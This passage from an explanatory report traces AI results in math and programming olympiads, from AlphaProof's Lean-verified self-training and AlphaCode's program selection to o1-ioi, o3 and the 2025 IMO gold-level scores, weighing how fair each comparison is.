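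Hubert and colleagues had to change AlphaZero's search to handle positions with several goals. For example, Lean's `constructor` tactic splits the goal "P and Q" into two goals, and proving only Q does not prove the theorem. At such points the search works first on the goal that looks hardest, which makes sense because the split is useless if either goal is impossible to prove.

### How the proof checker supplies the reward

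Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. Where a proof splits, only the longest branch counts. The three-tactic proof of `swap` therefore scores −2, because the split counts as one tactic and its two one-tactic branches together count as another. This rule also favors splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty. A proof that splits into branches of one and nine tactics scores −10, while one that splits into two branches of five scores −6, although both contain eleven tactics.

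A proof counts only if Lean's kernel, the small central program that checks complete proofs, accepts all of it. When the search finds a proof, AlphaProof runs it through the standard Lean software again and checks that it relies only on Lean's three usual axioms. AlphaProof then adds each step of the accepted proof to its training data and discards failed attempts. Training on these steps makes the network more likely to suggest the same tactic in the same position and better at estimating how much of the proof remains. With the stronger network, the next round of search solves problems that were previously out of reach, and AlphaProof adds those proofs to the training data too.

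This cycle depends on a verifier that almost never accepts a wrong proof. Suppose a weak prover gets 1 attempt in 1,000 right on a set of hard problems, and the verifier accepts every correct proof but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it would accept 100 correct proofs and 999 wrong ones. More than nine tenths of the new training data would then be wrong proofs of the kind this verifier misses, and further training would make the prover better at producing them. With Lean as the verifier, only the 100 correct proofs get through, so training can start from a very weak prover and doesn't need people to check the proofs.

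In AlphaGeometry, by contrast, the engine generated theorems together with their proofs, and the language model trained on these but never on problems it had failed to solve. Chervonyi and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to close the remaining gap.

The finished proofs can be very short and still hard to follow. Hubert and colleagues print one for Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO. It concerns four positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

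(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · a^a · b^b · c^c · d^d < 1.

AlphaProof's proof used two tactics. The first introduces a standard inequality between weighted averages, which implies that a^a · b^b · c^c · d^d is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second, `nlinarith`, is an existing tactic for proving inequalities, and it completes the proof using hints about the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a. AlphaProof chose the inequality and the hints. The rest came from Mathlib, a large volunteer-written library of definitions, theorems and tactics for Lean.

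### A supply of problems

AlphaProof needed millions of different statements in Lean to practice on, but people had written only a tiny fraction of that number. AlphaZero could start every game from the same board, but mathematics has no such starting position, and a prover that practices on one theorem learns little about others.

Hubert and colleagues produced AlphaProof's formal training problems by autoformalization. Lean experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand, and the team trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on these and on further examples that the model generated. To check new translations automatically, they used a low-compute version of AlphaProof to try to prove that the model's statement was equivalent to an expert's. The translator turned about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem.

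Many of the translations were wrong. Shortly before the contest, the process faithfully translated 60% of a sample of IMO problems on its first try. These errors did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise mathematical statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. It spent half its attempts on disproof, so it got useful practice even when a mistranslation had turned a theorem into a false statement.

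Another component chose which problems AlphaProof would attempt next. It favored problems that AlphaProof had not yet tried or had solved only some of the time, allowed more search after each failure, and mostly dropped problems that AlphaProof could prove every time.

Before the self-training, the proof network learned to predict text from about 300 billion words and word fragments of code and mathematics, then studied 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. Those stages took little compute compared with what followed. The translation work took about 100,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 1,000 TPUs (Google's own AI chips) for 100 days, and the main training took another 80,000. Hubert and colleagues say that most academic groups are likely to be unable to train on this scale.

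### Practicing on the problem at hand

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also uses test-time reinforcement learning, continuing to train during the exam. Gemini writes variants of the target problem in Lean, such as special cases, generalizations, possible intermediate results, and analogous questions. It then uses the most promising variants as examples for writing more, repeating this for up to fifteen rounds to produce hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof runs its full training cycle on these variants and the target problem until it proves the target or reaches its compute limit.

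Hubert and colleagues tested how AlphaProof's results improved with more computation on 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry. It solved 33.2% with two minutes on one TPU per problem, 43.7% with twelve hours, and 58.3% with test-time training that averaged 500 TPU-days per problem. Test-time training used a thousand times as much computation as the twelve-hour runs and raised the share solved by about 15 percentage points.

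The gains varied by branch of mathematics. At the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems, 72.6% of the algebra problems, and 20.3% of the problems in combinatorics, which deals with counting, arrangements, games and strategies.

### The 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the IMO released its problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, just as contestants may receive the problems in translation. The company had discussed the manual translation with its two judges, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems. The judges were mainly interested in whether the systems could solve the problems once they were formally stated.

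| Problem | Subject | System | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | Not solved | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | Not solved | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |

The total was 28 points, one short of gold. Problem 6 was the hardest of the contest, and only five students solved it.

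AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 by adding one point to the diagram. The problem asks for a proof that two angles add up to 180°. One of them has its vertex at the center of a triangle's inscribed circle, and its sides pass through the midpoints of two sides of the triangle. Contestants would typically use trigonometry or complex numbers, because few angle relationships connect the midpoints to that center. The added point, E, lies on the line from vertex B through the center, placed so that angle AEB is a right angle. It created pairs of similar triangles that connect the midpoint of AB to the rest of the figure, which let the engine complete the proof.

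Several of the other problems began with "find all" or similar wording, so the solver had to find the answer before proving it, and Lean is little help in finding answers. Hubert and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python, for 500 candidate answers to each of these problems, and the right one was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

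How good this result was depends on whether the systems are held to the students' time limit. The proofs were clearly correct, since Lean had checked AlphaProof's three and the judges gave all four solutions full marks. Gowers described finding such a non-obvious construction as "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". But on the hardware that Google DeepMind used, the systems would have finished only Problem 4 within the students' nine hours and scored 7 points.

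Relying on formal proof may also have kept the company from winning the gold medal. IMO graders award points for real progress on an unfinished problem, and one point on either combinatorics question would have been enough. A student without a proof can still write down a promising idea, but AlphaProof is built to deliver complete proofs, and a grader cannot easily mark a half-explored search tree.

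### What was narrow and what came from general models

Both systems were narrow in their input language, their measure of success and their search methods. AlphaGeometry 2 accepted only statements about plane figures. AlphaProof's rewards, its special treatment of split goals and the problem variants it generated at test time all require a theorem stated in Lean. Hubert and colleagues also added about 100 elementary theorems and some tactics of their own to those in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, which has since adopted many of them.

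General language models contributed more to AlphaProof than to AlphaGeometry 2. Gemini translated AlphaProof's training problems, guessed the answers and wrote the variants for test-time training. It didn't need to do any of this reliably, because Lean or AlphaProof caught the mistakes. A translator that is wrong 40% of the time is good enough, and so is a guesser that is right once in 500 tries. A general model could therefore be very useful to AlphaProof even though it could not be trusted to write an olympiad proof itself.

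The 2024 result is good evidence that specialized machinery was worth having at the time, but it doesn't show that a narrow system could have been built without general models. Without Gemini's translations, AlphaProof would have had a few thousand problems to practice on instead of 80 million.

### Where translation set the limit

A Lean prover can attempt only problems that someone has written in Lean, and three of the six problems in 2024 were hard to write that way. Mathlib lacked so much of olympiad geometry, including incircles, that experts could not practically state many geometry questions, so Google DeepMind needed a second system for Problem 4. The two combinatorics problems were hard to translate because such problems tend to describe a game or a process in everyday words, and every unstated assumption has to be made explicit. Expert translators tried and failed throughout the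 first day to write Problem 5 in Lean.

Machine translation was also weaker on combinatorics. In the sample of IMO problems, the translator succeeded on 81.3% of the algebra problems but only 33.3% of the combinatorics problems. As a side experiment during the contest, the team gave it the five non-geometry problems. It correctly translated problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

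Bad translations in its practice material may partly explain why AlphaProof failed at combinatorics, but the evidence doesn't settle it. AlphaProof solved 20.3% of the combinatorics problems in a set of 258 problems that experts had translated, so the statements it faced there were sound. It may have had too little practice material, or combinatorics may depend more on ideas that have no counterpart in a library of standard results. Christiano had taken the latter view when he doubted that a language model could improvise such ideas.

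The limit becomes more serious beyond contests. Olympiad problems draw on a fixed stock of concepts, nearly all of which Lean's users can define once and reuse. Research mathematicians keep inventing new concepts, and Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaProof would have to extend its library as well as search it. A prover that works in ordinary prose avoids the translation problem, but Lean can't check its proofs. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tried this approach on the same six problems with an experimental natural-language system built on Gemini. The company wrote that the results "showed great promise" but did not publish a score.

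## From AlphaCode to o3: a general model overtakes hand-built contest strategies, 2022 to early 2025

In programming contests, a system can read the task in ordinary English and submit a program, so nothing has to be translated into a formal language. But before submitting, it can test the program on only a few examples, and passing them gives much less assurance of correctness than a Lean proof does. Between 2022 and 2024, AI systems could write thousands of programs for each problem, so much of the engineering went into choosing which few to submit.

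### AlphaCode

DeepMind announced AlphaCode in February 2022 (Google DeepMind, *Competitive programming with AlphaCode*, 2022). *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team trained language models with up to 41 billion parameters on 715 gigabytes of public code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then on human solutions to about 13,000 contest problems. AlphaCode reads problem statements in English, but it is a specialized system because it only writes contest programs.

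AlphaCode solved, for example, a Codeforces problem of medium difficulty called Backspace. The program receives two strings, s and t, and has to decide whether someone typing s could end up with t by pressing the backspace key in place of some of the letters. If s is "ababa", then "ba" is possible and "bb" is not. AlphaCode's solution compares the two strings from the end. When the last letters match, it moves on to the next pair. When they differ, it drops two letters from s, because a backspace replaces one letter and deletes the one before it.

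AlphaCode searches for a correct program by writing up to a million candidates, half in Python and half in C++. To vary them, it adds a random difficulty rating and random topic labels to the problem statement each time. It then runs every program on the example tests printed with the problem and discards those that give a wrong answer, which removes about 99%. On roughly one problem in ten, no program passes these tests.

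The surviving programs can still number in the thousands, and many are wrong. The printed example for Backspace has four pairs of strings. A program that only checked whether s ends in t would answer all four correctly but fail on "abb" and "a", since a person can type "a" and "b" and then press backspace, leaving "a". To tell the programs apart, Li and colleagues trained a second model to write new test inputs. AlphaCode runs the surviving programs on these inputs and groups those with identical outputs into clusters. It doesn't need the correct outputs, because it only compares the programs with each other.

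AlphaCode then submits one program from each of the ten largest clusters, starting with the largest. This order worked best in testing, and Li and colleagues suggest that this is because correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect ones can be wrong in many different ways.

On problems published after its training data, AlphaCode's largest model solved 16.9% when it chose ten submissions from 1,000 programs and 31.8% when it chose them from a million. Clustering the programs raised the 31.8% to 34.2%. Discarding programs that failed the example tests mattered far more. Without this filtering, writing more programs barely helped, because almost all the programs it chose from were wrong.

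Li and colleagues also simulated entering AlphaCode in ten Codeforces contests from December 2021. On average it finished in the top 54.3%, about the level of the median contestant, and its estimated rating was 1238.

The AlphaCode team also varied the first stage of training for a smaller model, with about a billion parameters, and tested each version on contest problems. With 1,000 programs per problem, the version that started from GitHub code solved 12.4%, and the version that started from a broad collection of text, which included some code, solved 9.7%. With 100,000 programs, they solved 21.5% and 21.2%, while a version with no first stage solved 10.5%. Broad training was already nearly as useful as training on code if the model could make enough attempts.

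The other experiment measured how often wrong programs passed the tests, which depends on how much the tests cover. Li and colleagues read a sample of programs that had passed every test in their raw collection of problems and found that 62% were wrong. They then created extra tests by altering existing inputs, and kept an altered input only if 30 known correct programs agreed on its output. The extra tests cut the share of passing programs that were wrong to 4%.

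### AlphaCode 2

AlphaCode 2 kept the same basic procedure and replaced the model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a group of models that the company adapted from Gemini Pro, its general language model, by training it on about 15,000 contest problems and then on a smaller, higher-quality dataset. The system writes up to a million C++ programs per problem, and filtering leaves an average of 50,000. It clusters the remaining programs as before, but a second adapted copy of Gemini Pro now estimates how likely each program is to be correct and picks the best from each of the ten largest clusters.

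AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 recent Codeforces contests, while the original AlphaCode solved 25%. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 would outperform 85% of contestants and the original 46%. AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 programs per problem to match AlphaCode's performance with a million.

Google DeepMind changed the training data and the selection step along with the model, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to Gemini. Still, Li and colleagues had predicted a similar gain. In their experiments, the share of problems solved rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in the number of programs generated, and that amount was greater for larger models. A better model could therefore solve the same share of problems with far fewer programs.

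The search was still expensive, and Google DeepMind called AlphaCode 2 "too costly to operate at scale." It also acknowledged that the system depended heavily on being able to discard obviously bad programs. When a human specified more properties that a correct program should have, AlphaCode 2's estimated standing rose above the 90th percentile.

### o1 and its contest version

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a general-purpose reasoning model. The earlier, non-reasoning GPT-4o had a Codeforces rating of 808, while an early version of o1 reached 1258 and o1 reached 1673. OpenAI had also trained o1 to run code, so it could test and repair a program before answering.

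OpenAI then adapted o1 for the 2024 IOI, producing o1-ioi. In its February 2025 paper, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI reports that it resumed o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems, C++ and the IOI's submission format. Ahmed El-Kishky (2024) calls o1-ioi a "specialized variant" in a talk abstract, *OpenAI's o1 Competing on IOI*, but in this report's terms it is an adapted model.

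The harness around o1-ioi was a more elaborate version of AlphaCode's. The IOI awards points by subtask, so OpenAI split each task into separate documents, each describing only one subtask. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, although OpenAI gives the figure elsewhere in its paper as 10,000 for each task.

To compare the candidate programs, the model wrote small C++ programs that generated random test inputs, and others that checked whether an input obeyed the subtask's rules. The harness kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, and collected 256 inputs for each subtask. It then clustered the candidates by their outputs on these inputs.

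The ranking step scored each program using a learned estimate of its quality, any errors on the generated inputs and whether it failed the public tests. A cluster's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for each submission already made from that cluster. OpenAI chose the penalty sizes that earned the most points in simulations of earlier IOIs.

The harness submitted up to 50 programs per task, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest down. It also used programs that had solved one subtask to check candidates for harder ones. For example, one subtask might allow lists of up to 10 numbers and a harder one up to 100,000. Once a program has earned full marks on the short lists, its answers for them are almost certainly right, so the harness can reject any candidate for the harder subtask that gives a different answer on a short list, without submitting it.

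The Codeforces ratings separate some of these ingredients:

| System | What changed | Rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | General reasoning model | 1673 | |
| o1-ioi, model alone | More reinforcement learning on programming | 1807 | 134 |
| o1-ioi with a simple filter | Rejects programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 285 |
| o1-ioi with the full strategy | Adds clustering and ranking | 2214 | 122 |
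| o3 | Later general model | 2724 | 510 |

Specialization added 541 points to o1's rating. Under the Codeforces formula, the full o1-ioi system would finish ahead of o1 about 96% of the time. More than half the gain came from the filter, which is the least specialized part, since any sensible programmer checks a program against the printed examples. OpenAI did not report a rating for the original o1 with the same filter. If the filter alone would have helped o1 almost as much, the extra training and the elaborate ranking added far fewer than 541 points.

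o1's starting rating is also uncertain. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a later OpenAI document that gives it as 1841, and Weights & Biases' *OpenAI roles out o3, o4-Mini and Codex CLI* gives 1891. A later version of o1 or a different test procedure could explain the difference. Measured from those ratings, the gain from specialization would be 373 or 323 points, which is still substantial but smaller than the 541 points from one set of tests.

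### The 2024 Olympiad in Informatics

The 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) took place in Egypt in September, and o1-ioi competed live under the same time and submission limits as the contestants. It scored 213 points out of 600. According to the IOI's official statistics, the threshold was 359.71 for gold and 216.97 for bronze, so o1-ioi missed a bronze medal by about four points. Its score placed it at the 49th percentile of the 362 contestants.

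| System | Submissions per task | How the system chose them | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 |
| o1-ioi, live | 50 | Full strategy | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3, after the contest | 50 | Most computation used | 395.64 |

Fifty random choices from the same pool would have earned 156 points on average, so the hand-built strategy added 57. With 10,000 submissions per task and no selection strategy, o1-ioi would have scored 362.14, just enough for gold. The model had therefore written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the hand-built strategy did not select many of them. Better selection could have added up to 149 points without improving the model's ability to write programs.

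An OpenAI researcher who posts on Codeforces as yummy published the programs that scored the 362.14 points. They earned full marks on the task Nile, 79.64 on Message and 71.5 on Sphinx, but only 30 to 44 on each of the other three tasks. One reader pointed out that even the 44 points on Hieroglyphs would have placed the model fourth on that task among the contestants in Egypt.

With 10,000 tries, a program might also pass the tests by luck. Another reader suspected that the Message program had done so, because it seemed to depend on a mistaken idea, but looked again and concluded that it was correct.

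### A later model with a simpler method

With o3, OpenAI no longer divided tasks into subtasks, clustered the programs or used a collection of generated tests outside the model. In a rerun of the 2024 IOI, o3 received each task's original statement in a single prompt and wrote 1,024 programs for it. OpenAI then submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate. o3 scored 395.64, about 36 points above the gold threshold and 183 above o1-ioi's live result.

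The rule of submitting the programs that took the longest thought may work because a model that thinks for longer has usually spent some of the time finding and fixing errors, though it may also think for a long time because it is lost. The rule requires no knowledge of programming, so a developer could apply it to almost any task that allows several attempts.

An earlier version of o3 reached a Codeforces rating of 2724. That is 510 points above the full o1-ioi system, enough to finish ahead of it about 95% of the time. OpenAI estimated that o3 would rank among the world's 200 best active competitors, though the very best humans were still much stronger. o3 solved three of the 24 test problems with a listed difficulty of 3000 or more.

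OpenAI attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning without "human-engineered test-time strategies". That explanation fits the IOI result well but the Codeforces result less so, because o3's Codeforces entries also went through a learned scoring function. According to an appendix to the paper, this function ranked 1,162 programs for each problem and chose up to ten to submit.

The appendix lists how many of the 1,162 programs were correct for each problem, so we can estimate how much the ranking helped. On one problem with a difficulty of 2300, only six were correct. Ten programs chosen at random would have had a 5% chance of including a correct one, yet the top-ranked program was correct. o3 solved 17 problems at least once where ten random choices would have failed more often than not. Random selection would have solved about two of these, and the learned ranking solved 11.

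The scoring function was learned, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim that humans had not designed o3's strategy. But it does mean that a good part of the 2724 rating came from a selection step outside the model's chain of thought. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the scoring function, or whether it works for anything except code.

### Checking a fast program against a slow one

A contest program has to be correct and fast, but for many problems a correct, slow program is much easier to write. Competitive programmers use the slow program to test the fast one on small random inputs, a technique called stress testing.

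Take the problem of finding the largest possible sum of consecutive numbers in a list. A slow program can try every starting point and every end point:

```
def slow(a):
    n = len(a)
    return max(sum(a[i:j]) for i in range(n) for j in range(i + 1, n + 1))

def fast(a):
    best = run = 0
    for x in a:
        run = max(0, run + x)
        best = max(best, run)
    return best
```

A list of 200,000 numbers has about 20 billion such stretches, so `slow` would exceed any contest's time limit. The second program, `fast`, goes through the list once and is fast enough, but it wrongly returns 0 when every number is negative, as if choosing no numbers were allowed. The problem's printed examples may not include such a list, but randomly generated short lists soon will. When `slow([-3])` returns −3 and `fast([-3])` returns 0, the programmer knows something is wrong.

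After the 2024 IOI, a reader of yummy's post asked whether o1-ioi had done this. Someone on OpenAI's side described the hand-built selection strategy in reply and said it would be "super cool" if a model could one day do stress testing without human heuristics.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, published in February 2025, shows o3 checking its own code. In the paper's example, o3 wrote a fast solution to a problem about strings. It then wrote a brute-force version and a test that ran both programs on random strings of up to four letters, using only "a" and "b". The programs agreed every time. OpenAI reports that o3 often checks its solutions this way when they are hard to verify.

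Like this routine, o1-ioi's harness generated inputs and compared programs, but it compared thousands of finished programs and could only choose among them. When o3 finds a disagreement in the middle of its chain of thought, it can correct the program and test it again. One attempt can therefore do what previously took many, which may be why o3 used at most about a tenth as many programs.

Stress testing has a weakness because o3 writes both programs. If it misreads the problem, the slow and fast versions will probably share the mistake and give the same wrong answers.

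Competitive programmers have discussed stress testing in public for years, so o3's training data probably included the idea before the reinforcement learning from which OpenAI says the strategy "emerged." Rewarding working programs would then have taught o3 when to use the technique, rather than the technique itself. Either way, OpenAI's engineers did not have to write the procedure into a harness for each contest, which is consistent with the argument in Sutton's essay. The strategy also shows a model organizing several steps of work toward a goal, though only within a fixed problem.

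### Whether the comparison is fair

OpenAI's experiment doesn't establish that general training beats specialized training, because o3 had other advantages over o1-ioi. When it announced the finished o3, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude" in both training compute and the reasoning done at test time. OpenAI hasn't published a fair test, which would give two copies of the same model equal budgets and use one budget for contest training and a harness and the other for broad reinforcement learning.

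OpenAI took 1,024 samples per task from o3 and at least 10,000 from o1-ioi, but it did not publish how much computation went into each program, so the counts alone don't show how much computation o3 saved. If o3 used ten times as much computation per program, the saving could largely disappear. OpenAI claims that o3 outperforms o1 in ChatGPT at equal cost and speed, so o3's advantage in ordinary use does not depend only on longer reasoning. That claim covers the cost of running the model, not training it.

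The IOI comparison is also weaker because o1-ioi had one chance in a live contest, while o3 attempted the tasks afterwards. OpenAI used a later version of o3 than it had for Codeforces, with more recent training data. It says that the contest took place after the training data ended and that a search found no copies of the tasks in the data. But its researchers already knew the tasks when they ran o3, and they don't explain how they chose the rule of submitting the 50 programs that took o3 the most computation to produce. If they tried several rules and reported the best result, the score would be somewhat inflated. O3 scored 36 points above the gold threshold, which leaves some room for this, but not much.

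It is also unclear how general o3's training was. OpenAI released o3 as a model for many kinds of work, and in that sense it is general, but the company has not disclosed how much of its reinforcement learning used contest problems. During training, the researchers tracked o3's progress on a set of mostly easier Codeforces problems, so they were at least monitoring its contest programming. The comparison with o1-ioi may partly be between a model with a little extra contest training at the end and a much larger model with plenty of it mixed in throughout.

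General models did less well in evaluations outside OpenAI. In mid-2025, *Humanity's Last Code Exam* compared several models' results with the medal thresholds of past contests. The best results reached silver level at the IOI and gold level at the ICPC World Finals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned the equivalent of five bronzes and one silver across the IOIs.

*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, contrasting OpenAI's gold-level claim for o3 with a benchmark study by olympiad medalists in which leading models solved none of the hardest problems. In its own experiments, even the much later GPT-5.5, at a medium setting and with a single attempt, scored below the average contestant on every IOI task but one. The comparison is not like-for-like, because contestants had far more than one attempt. Still, the result suggests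 that repeated attempts and long thinking account for much of what people call a model's olympiad level.

These objections weaken the claim about training methods more than the commercial lesson. A company deciding whether to build a contest system needs to know how long that system would stay ahead, whether or not the comparison is fair. The adapted o1-ioi competed in September 2024, and by February 2025 OpenAI had reported better results from its next general model, which it was developing anyway. The new model's gains also carried over to other work, where the part of o1-ioi's harness that handled IOI subtasks would not have helped. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 faults from real software projects, OpenAI reported a 22.8% improvement over o1 without any specialized strategy.

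A developer could respond by adapting each new general model. OpenAI did not report results for o3 with the extra training and full strategy that had added 541 points to o1, so it is unclear whether this would be worthwhile. The strategy might have added much less to o3, because o3 already did some of its own testing, or it might have raised o3's rating well above 2724.

Evidence from the following year was mixed on whether hand-built strategies still helped. OpenAI replaced its fine-tuned system with several general models and a light harness for the 2025 IOI, and rose from the 49th percentile to the 98th (The Decoder, 2025). In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) brought a weaker general model to a gold-level score on the same contest with a purpose-built procedure that again relied on many attempts.

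## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad: general models reach gold

Tests cannot check a proof written in ordinary prose, and in the first half of 2025 language models still wrote such proofs badly. Shortly before that year's IMO, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that the best general models could solve two of the six problems on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a similar national contest. Prediction markets put the chance of an AI winning IMO gold by the end of the year below 20%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Within three days in July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores from language models that wrote their proofs in prose.

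### Two scores of 35

OpenAI announced its result on July 19, just after the closing ceremony. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the account of Alexander Wei, who led the work. An experimental reasoning model, which OpenAI did not plan to release for several months, read the official problem statements and worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet access or tools. It wrote proofs for Problems 1 to 5 but not for Problem 6. Three former IMO medalists graded each proof independently, outside the IMO's own marking, and had to agree on the score. They gave the model 35 points out of 42.

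Google DeepMind followed on July 21 with *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), which reports the same total on the same five problems. The model was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer about hard questions. It also worked from the official statements, wrote in prose and finished within the 4.5-hour limit. IMO coordinators, who mark the students' scripts, graded its proofs. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score and said the graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow."

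A score of 35 was exactly the threshold for gold, and 67 of the 630 contestants reached it.

In *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, Ernest Davis says that Google's proofs could go into a textbook with little editing, and compares OpenAI's to an informal talk by an inexperienced speaker who keeps muttering reassurances.

Google's claim that the IMO had "officially graded and certified" its result is open to dispute. One of the contest's graders, in *IMO 2025* (2025), called any claim of official grading a misrepresentation at best, because asking a few individual coordinators is not the same as using channels endorsed by everyone in charge of the problems and marking. The grader also said that employees of an AI company approached graders with laptops at the dinner after the closing ceremony and asked them to mark solutions on the spot. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says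 such marking leaves out the confidential marking schemes, the arguments of the team leaders, and the discussion among coordinators that keeps marks consistent. Neither account names the company with the laptops. Luong and Lockhart's closing note says that the IMO confirmed the answers as complete and correct but did not validate the system or the process behind them.

I doubt that a stricter procedure would have changed either score. Marking schemes matter most when an answer earns partial credit, but both companies claimed full marks on five problems and zero on the other. Both also published their proofs, so anyone could check them for mistakes. A commenter on the coordinator's post who read both sets of answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 found them long-winded in places but expected them to get full marks. The graders' complaint is stronger when applied to the test conditions, which nobody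 outside the companies supervised.

### Problem 6

Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid of squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The tiles can be any size but cannot overlap.

On a 4 × 4 grid, the obvious plan is to leave a diagonal bare, which takes six tiles. Moving the bare squares makes room for a larger tile in the middle and saves one. Each letter here is a tile, and each dot is a bare square:

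```
. A A A          A . B B
D . B B          A C C .
E E . C          . C C D
F F F .          E E . D

6 tiles          5 tiles
```

The diagonal plan takes 4,048 tiles on the full grid, and the best plan takes 2,112. A contestant has to find the better pattern and then prove that 2,111 tiles are never enough, wherever the bare squares go. Epoch AI infers from the published marks that no language model found even the right number. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, points out that only six students solved the problem completely and only 55 others earned any points on it.

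Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale where the easiest IMO problems score 5. He rated Problem 6 at 50, as he has only two other IMO problems since 2000. He rated the other five problems in 2025 between 5 and 25, while the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. The contest was a poor measure of progress because it had no problems rated between 25 and 50. A model that could solve problems rated 40 would have scored the same 35 points as one that could solve nothing rated above 25.

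A direct approach works on most of the problems the models solved. In Problem 3, for example, contestants have to describe every function that satisfies a certain divisibility condition. Because the condition holds for all positive whole numbers, they can substitute different values, including primes, and learn a good deal from each. Both companies' proofs take this approach, much as a human's would.

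Problem 1 was the easiest for humans but gave the models more trouble. The task is to find how many lines of a certain kind can appear in a set of n lines that covers a triangle of dots. The human solution begins with the observation that if n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape, so only the case n = 3 needs detailed work. Both models took paragraphs of algebra to prove this reduction, while Chen's solution does it in one sentence. Epoch AI suspects that the models lack the spatial intuition to see it.

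Epoch AI considers the models' reliability the real achievement. Each company submitted one proof per problem, and all ten were free of logical gaps. Wei also said that OpenAI's model gave no solution to Problem 6 because it "knew" it didn't have a correct one. This ability would be useful, since a reader can spend hours on a wrong proof, but the claim rests on Wei's account of a single problem.

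### Training on answers that are hard to check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, which is easy to produce when the answer is a number. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a program can mark it instantly. An IMO proof runs to several pages, and OpenAI's Noam Brown said that an expert may take hours to grade one. A month before the contest, Fields medalist Terence Tao had said on a podcast that nobody could hire enough people to grade proofs for training.

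A careless automatic grader can't replace Lean, because its mistakes would affect the training. Wei said that progress on the IMO required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards, and Brown said that OpenAI had developed new techniques for tasks that are hard to verify. Neither described the techniques. An obvious possibility is that OpenAI used a second language model to grade each proof against written criteria. Other groups have since published methods of this kind, but OpenAI did not say that it had used one.

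The other factor was longer thinking time. Brown said that o1 thought for seconds, OpenAI's Deep Research tool for minutes, and the new model for hours, and that the new model also used its thinking more efficiently. Wei measured the same change by how long top human solvers need per problem on successive tests, which rose from about a tenth of a minute for grade-school word problems to ten minutes for the Invitational and 100 minutes for the IMO.

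Google's model also used what Luong and Lockhart call parallel thinking, exploring several possible solutions at once and combining them before answering. This allows more work within a time limit, since ten lines of thought running for four hours amount to forty hours of work. Google also trained the model by reinforcement learning on more data about multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. It is unclear whether OpenAI ran lines of thought in parallel. The Decoder reported hints of a system with several cooperating agents, while Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, said that there was no evaluation harness.

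Neither company said how large its model was, how much computation the five proofs took, how many attempts the model made at each problem, how it chose the proof to submit, or what judged the proofs during training. OpenAI did not publish its prompts or say how much olympiad material its training data contained. Google did not publish its hints or say whether the model studied the solutions it received during training or could consult them during the contest. Without figures from either company, *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* estimated with 80% confidence that running the model had cost more than $1 million. Dolinar said the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computation, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*.

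### How general the two models were

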